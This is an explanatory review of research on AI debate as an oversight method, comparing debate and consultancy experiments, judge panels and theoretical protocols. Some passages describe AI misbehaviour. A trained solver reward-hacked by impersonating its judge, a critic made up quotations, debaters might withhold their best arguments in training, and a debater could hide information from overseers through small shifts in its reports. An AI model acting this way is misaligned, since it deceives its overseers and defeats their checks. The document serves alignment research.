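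In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the true case also had a correcting conversation, and it didn't undo their change of mind. This is weak evidence that rebuttal works only against false claims, because the correcting model's task was to find false claims, not to win the argument. A determined opponent would have attacked the true claims as well. The model that promoted the conspiracy also had no chance to reply to the correction.

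In one-sided experiments, a lone adviser with the wrong answer can persuade an uninformed listener about as well as one with the right answer. Research on AI debate recreates this situation in a setup called consultancy. If the truth does better when two sides argue, the improvement probably has to come from what the opponent adds, such as a missing fact or a contradiction that the listener can check for herself.

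## Experiments on AI debate with a weaker judge

Unlike the persuasion experiments, experiments on AI debate give each debater an opponent. Most compare how accurate judges are after a debate with how accurate they are unaided or after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

### Stories the judge had not read

Early experiments used people in every role and drew on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one or two turns before judges who lacked full access to the text. The debates did not make the judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

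Michael and colleagues found debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy in longer exchanges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. A debater could choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one, which is close to the ban on forgery that Milgrom and Roberts assumed. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

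Debaters had revealed an average of 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate. Consultants revealed 5.8%, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges had little reason to believe a consultant's claims without a quotation, but in a debate they could learn something from a claim the opponent failed to refute.

Facing an opponent hurt dishonest advocates much more than honest ones. Dishonest consultants, who argued unopposed, fooled the judge 40% of the time, while the false side won only 16% of debates. Honest consultants must have won about 88% of the time to produce the overall consultancy accuracy of 74%, and the true side won 84% of debates.

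Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made each wrong decision. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third of the failed debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before the debaters could respond to her reasoning. These categories overlap, and the percentages come from only about 25 failed consultancies and 25 failed debates.

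The researchers took this as a good sign for debate, because more skilled debaters should neglect less evidence, while more skilled consultants should hide it better. But they acknowledge that training would improve dishonest debaters too. The comparison between debate and consultancy was also somewhat loose, since they began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June.

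Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, so there was less deception for an opponent to expose.

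Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results with language models as debaters, again hiding the text from the judges. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Debate also helped weaker AI judges, and Carro and colleagues report that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

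### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. In many of these tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with hidden texts. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and Carro and colleagues add that it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

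*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues. It concludes that judges are more accurate after debate than after consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. But this may not show that debate helps the judge. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on her own, 70 after consultancy and 80 after debate. She would do 10 points better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than she did alone.

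### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject people already had opinions about, unlike the science fiction stories. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued as debater or consultant, citing sources the researchers gave it. The table shows the percentage of claims the judges got right before and after hearing its arguments.

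| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Roughly half of this difference came from the harm consultants did. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a consultant contradicted them. Among sceptics, the final difference was only 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

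The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges whose beliefs make them much less accurate.

Carro and colleagues selected people so that about half held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a more specific question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged one exchange, and the five human experiments produced 507 decisions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

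The debate group's 16-point rise was statistically significant, but these judges began below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their score by about nine points. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have gained this way. The percentages also suggest that the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

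Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They showed some people a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

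### AI models as judges

Eight AI models also judged the debates by Claude Opus 4.5, and most did not benefit. When the researchers assigned them no beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The five larger models answered between 85% and 93% of questions correctly before the debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. The debaters therefore had little to tell them. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, their starting accuracy fell to about 50%. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the other three.

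Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to adopt a human participant's background and beliefs and shared these with the debaters.

### Panels of judges

A panel might do better than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers into group votes after the experiments. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by the judges' confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

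Human judges did not become more accurate after talking to each other. Groups of two to four people spent three to ten minutes discussing the debate they had read, and individual accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved from 54% to 57%, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven AI judges. They instructed some members to hold a true general belief and the rest a false one, so that one side always had a majority of one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

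In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, minority judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This is the opposite of the "truth wins" pattern that Trouche and colleagues found when people discussed a logic puzzle. But the difference was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues controlled for the judges' confidence (*p* = 0.22).

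In panels of seven that mixed different models, minorities with the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those with the true belief gave it up 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The improvement could have come from the models having different blind spots or from the different personas the researchers gave them. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy in any kind of panel.

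### Winning by rhetoric

A debater might also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring.** The debater tried to fix the judge's attention on information introduced early.
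- **Verbosity.** The debater spoke at greater length and gave an additional reason.
- **Fallacies.** The debater used faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon.** The debater used technical or legal language that added nothing to the argument.

Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise reach the right verdict in 60 debates out of 100, they would reach it in about 69 when the correct side used such a technique and about 51 when the other side did.

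The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The average therefore probably overstates the effect of these techniques in unselected debates. It may be more relevant to training, which would also favour arguments that had worked on a judge.

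Human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The two stories that put that side first may have been easier, since the speaking order was fixed within each of the only four stories used. Overall, the figures imply that they were right only slightly more than half the time.

The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may already have been better judges, so the figures don't show that telling everyone to look for physical evidence would help. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy group, so we can't tell whether an opponent made rhetoric more or less effective.

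### Does a critic need to know more than the judge?

An overseer of AI will often see the work but not know whether it is right. For example, she may have a program's full code and still miss the case in which it fails. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples.

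A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with reasons. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. This was fairer than a version where the adviser must defend a falsehood, because the proposer had reached the answer itself.

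In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had checked the answer in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

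Debate can therefore help without hidden information, but probably only if the critic is more capable than the judge in some relevant way. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions because both failed together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

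In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read a full debate or only the opening statements. A single independent criticism may therefore be enough when the aim is only to check an answer.

### Training models to win

Irving and his co-authors proposed using the judge's verdict as a training reward. This demands more of the judge, because a model that practises on her thousands of times can learn exactly which mistakes she makes. When a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task well, researchers call it reward hacking.

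An early attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) succeeded by training models through debates against copies of themselves (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They used questions from QuALITY, as Michael and colleagues had.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the simplest version, the solver earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

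Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and did not decline afterward. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain at the peak is small, but the stability matters because developers who don't have the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

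These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

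The critic was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and it learned to find fault with nearly everything. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution. The judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more accurate, although this had made no difference with the stronger judge.

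Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needs less computation. It generated many solutions to each of 28 problems and favoured those that the judge rated most highly. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge saw only the solution, but not when a critic also took part. Also selecting the most effective criticisms had no detectable effect on accuracy, though with so few problems the study could have missed a modest effect.

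### What separated success from failure

The table compares the main designs. Unless it says otherwise, the percentages are the judge's accuracy after debate and after consultancy.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | What the judges lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | People | Full access to the text | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | The story, except for verified quotations | 84% against 74% |
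| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | The story, except for verified quotations | 78% against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People and weaker AI models | The text | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | Weaker AI models | Often only ability | Smaller gains over consultancy; no consistent gain over answering alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People with prior beliefs | Knowledge of the research | 70% against 60% |
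| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, about half with false beliefs | Specialist knowledge | 58% against 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Probably little | 79% against 77%, both lower than before |
| Liu and colleagues | AI models, one using rhetorical techniques | People | The full detective story | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the manipulated side; no consultancy |
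| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Weaker AI models | Ability | Gains in three of five pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini, trained to win | A weaker Gemini model | Ability | Solver's peak accuracy 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic |

Hiding information from the judge did not guarantee that debate would help. Parrish and colleagues found no gain from short debates, and GPT-4 made poor use of the verified quotations that helped human debaters. Debate worked best when a capable debater could point to decisive evidence that the judge could check, such as a passage from a story or an input that makes a program fail.

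The judges in the COVID-19 and technology experiments had to rely on more unverified claims, and they were less accurate than judges who read verified quotations. The questions and judges also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. The results from the detective stories suggest the same pattern, since judges there heard two interpretations of much the same evidence and did little better than chance.

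A judge also has to check evidence when she can. The judges that accepted false quotations or stopped testing answers had everything they needed to check them. Software can do some of this work, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where it guaranteed that each highlighted passage came from the story.

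## Which courtroom findings carry over to AI debate

An AI developer can copy the advocates in a debate and train them on the judge's decisions, which a court cannot do with its lawyers. Copying removes some familiar weaknesses of adversarial trials, but this training creates a new one.

### Equal opponents

Michael and colleagues asked which standard criticisms of adversarial trials would still apply to AI debate. One criticism is that the better lawyer tends to win, as the studies of randomly assigned lawyers suggest. A developer can largely avoid this by having the same model argue both sides. The developer can also give both copies the same evidence, so neither can introduce a document the other has never seen.

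Matching debaters removes the effects of money and talent, but it doesn't make the two answers equally hard to defend, and it can't give the true one an advantage. If the judge finds the false answer more plausible, evenly matched debaters may still lead her to it.

Two copies of a model may also share blind spots. If the model always misreads a certain kind of statistical table, neither copy will catch the other's error, whereas an opposing expert with different training might. A developer could use two different models, but then one might be the better debater.

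Copying a debater also allows a kind of cross-examination that no court can use. A human witness can adjust his story once he sees where the questions are heading. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. Barnes and Christiano introduced the rule because dishonest debaters would say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning suited them.

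### Long debates and limited attention

Adversarial trials are also slow and expensive, which is one reason so many cases end in plea bargains. Michael and colleagues point out that long debates are much more practical when machines conduct them. But a human judge is still expensive and may make more mistakes as the debate goes on.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who checks an AI system's argument piece by piece and rejects it as soon as a check fails. Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones by mistake. If a true claim has a 95% chance of passing each check, it will pass all five of five checks about 77% of the time and all twenty of twenty about 36% of the time. Several small checks can still be better than one large one, because a person who can reliably compare two entries in a schedule may be unable to verify a long proof as a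 whole.

### Why not train a neutral investigator?

Critics of adversarial trials can recommend a neutral magistrate instead. Michael and colleagues reply that an AI magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and nobody yet knows how to provide one, which is why researchers are studying debate. A state can appoint an official with a legal duty to look for evidence on both sides, and other officials can discipline him if he doesn't. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), however, note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutional structures do not constrain AI systems.

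Opposition may not always be the best way to train a model. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who don't know in advance what will convince the judge and have to learn it from her verdicts. They constructed problems that opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating debater still raises objections, but to help the judge reach the right answer. To use this method, a developer would have to know that both models really had that aim, which brings back the problem with the magistrate.

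### Choosing and training the judge

AI developers can choose their judges and questions more freely than courts, which draw jurors from the public and need a verdict in every trial. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested testing people on questions with known answers, selecting and training the best judges, and not using debate on topics that people judge badly. They hoped to find "superjudges" similar to the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals.

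"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" called on social scientists to begin testing AI debate with people as the debaters, because the AI systems of the time could not debate well. In one informal trial, two experts argued about a computer science question, and the layperson judging them sided with the dishonest expert. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out. In a later debate on a different question, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that judges in AI debate should take an active part, unlike the passive judge of adversarial procedure.

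Irving and Askell also suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing abilities and biases. A good judge can follow arguments she could never have thought of, while a biased one may accept anything that supports her bias. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability.

Carro and colleagues found this pattern in AI judges. In panels of three copies of one model, debate raised judges' accuracy from 91% to 97% when they held a true general belief and lowered it from 11% to 4% when they held a false one. Debate improved the overall accuracy of their human judges, about half of whom held false beliefs, so people may be above the threshold on some questions where these models are below it.

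### Practising on the same judge

A trial lawyer usually argues before a given jury only once, while a model in training may argue before the same judge, or an AI imitation of that judge, thousands of times.

Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time, and her only weakness is a misleading kind of graph that comes up in 2 cases out of 100. A lawyer who doesn't know about this weakness will rarely benefit from it, but a model that discovers it can put such a graph in every debate. The judge's accuracy before the model is trained is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy afterwards. The Gemini model that learned to impersonate its judge had found a weakness of this kind.

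Training can also strengthen the honest side, since it rewards a debater for learning to expose its opponent's tricks. Michael and colleagues therefore warn against practising only with models already trained to be honest, because those models may not lie well enough to teach an opponent how to answer convincing lies. But exposing a trick helps only if the judge can follow the explanation.

Whether the judge's mistakes are random also matters. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, leaving only systematic ones. Random mistakes don't cancel out for a defendant, who has only one trial.

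Lechner and colleagues are less reassuring about a judge's occasional mistakes. For any number *d* greater than 1, they describe a problem that debaters can learn after *d* errors if the judge is always right. If she gives *k* wrong verdicts, any learning method will make a number of errors at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. The debate problems are worst cases, so they don't show how much a few wrong verdicts would harm typical training.

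### Arguments too long for anyone to check

An honest debater can narrow a dispute to one small claim that the judge can check only if they know where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a quick mathematical test can show that 8,051 is not prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater who wants to pass it off as prime might claim that no whole number from 2 to 45 divides it, and that none from 46 to 89 does. (These ranges are enough because any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root.) One of the claims must be false, and the opponent has to say which. Here a calculator soon shows that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the second claim is false. For a number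 hundreds of digits long, the test is still quick, but no known method for ordinary computers can find the divisors in a reasonable time. The opponent would know that one of the claims was false but could only guess which.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the opponent picks a step at random for the judge to check, that step will be sound 999 times out of 1,000. Even if she checked 100 random steps, she would miss the flaw 90% of the time. She could hardly tell this argument from an honest one of the same length, because every step she checked in the honest one would be sound and a dishonest opponent could still insist that it contained a mistake.

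Barnes and Christiano doubt that the example with prime numbers would fool a judge, who could learn that finding divisors is unusually hard. But they built less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. They chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. They then defended that claim in the same way, and so on. Someone who does this many times will probably rely on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

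In Krone's second trial, the defence experts could say what they thought was wrong with the bite-mark evidence. An opposing expert can't do that with an obfuscated argument, so even an ideal juror would get no help from them. This problem may be common, because experts often have good reason to be confident of an answer they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant obstacle in their debates about short stories, where debaters could quote the text and didn't have to break their arguments into steps.

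### Making the critic give probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

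Suppose the prover's argument consists of ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the older rules, the critic would have to name the false claim and would guess wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, the estimator can say that the argument as a whole fails and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

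0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover therefore can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero with a limited amount of extra computation. But that amount includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so each step can contain only a few claims.

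Even if all ten of an honest prover's claims are true, a dishonest estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and say that exactly one of them must be false. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, but together they make a sound argument look worthless.

The proposal therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each supporting claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so *ρ* is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the conclusion changes. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each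 step could create up to a 100% chance that the conclusion changes.

The honest prover must also know whether each smaller claim is true. If it has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its case even when the conclusion is true. Like a burden of proof, this protects against false conclusions by giving up some true ones. The protocol still can't distinguish sound long, fragile arguments from unsound ones, so part of the original problem remains unsolved.

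### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work by producing false results. Their argument has four parts:

- Debate training has continued until neither debater can do much better by changing its strategy.
- At that point, the agent rarely gives wrong answers.
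- Wrong answers stay rare in use, because debate and training continue.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

In one imagined scenario for AI debate, the agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each job. Trials are very different, because a single wrong verdict can send an innocent person to prison for decades.

The first part fails if a model deliberately withholds its best arguments in training, so that training never reinforces them. This would be like two lawyers secretly agreeing not to mention a fact. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition assumes that the parties' interests really conflict, and two copies of one model may have more in common than two lawyers do. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out this kind of withholding.

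Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgments to be among the hardest things to secure for a safety case based on AI debate. They suggest, among other things, letting debaters block kinds of claims that people systematically misjudge, much as courts exclude some evidence. Someone would have to know which claims those are, and judges who screen scientific evidence have had trouble with a similar task. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

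### Nine judges, two opinions

Another possible protection is a panel of judges, if their mistakes are independent enough for Condorcet's theorem to help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 questions.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Kohli measured how much the panel was worth with the formula

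effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The best single model beat the panel on two further sets of questions. Human answers were less alike, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three sets. But Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people gave, so a reasonable reading that the models shared and most people rejected would count as a shared error. The models were also classifying sentences, and debates might affect them differently.

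*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models judging whether answers were correct. The best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. Discussion among the models didn't help either.

Shared errors are an even bigger problem in training, because debaters that learn from a panel's verdicts will tend to find the mistakes most of its members make. Adding another judge who makes the same mistakes doesn't protect against this.

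### A correct verdict can still do harm

Even a judge who always picks the true side may still be manipulated. Suppose a lawyer wins a deserved acquittal but keeps mentioning during the trial that the victim's neighbour had a key. The neighbour did have a key, and the verdict is correct, but the jurors may leave wrongly suspecting the neighbour.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses this possibility mathematically. A debater can often win with several different sets of true statements, so it can choose the set that also serves another purpose. In the paper's model, one debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can successfully challenge only those that are too far from the truth. The debater can therefore shift each report slightly without losing, and the pattern of shifts can carry information unrelated to the question. The total amount of this information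 can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The paper measures what the transcript reveals, which may differ from what a judge comes to believe. As a partial remedy, it proposes having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden influence but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the debate conveys nothing else.
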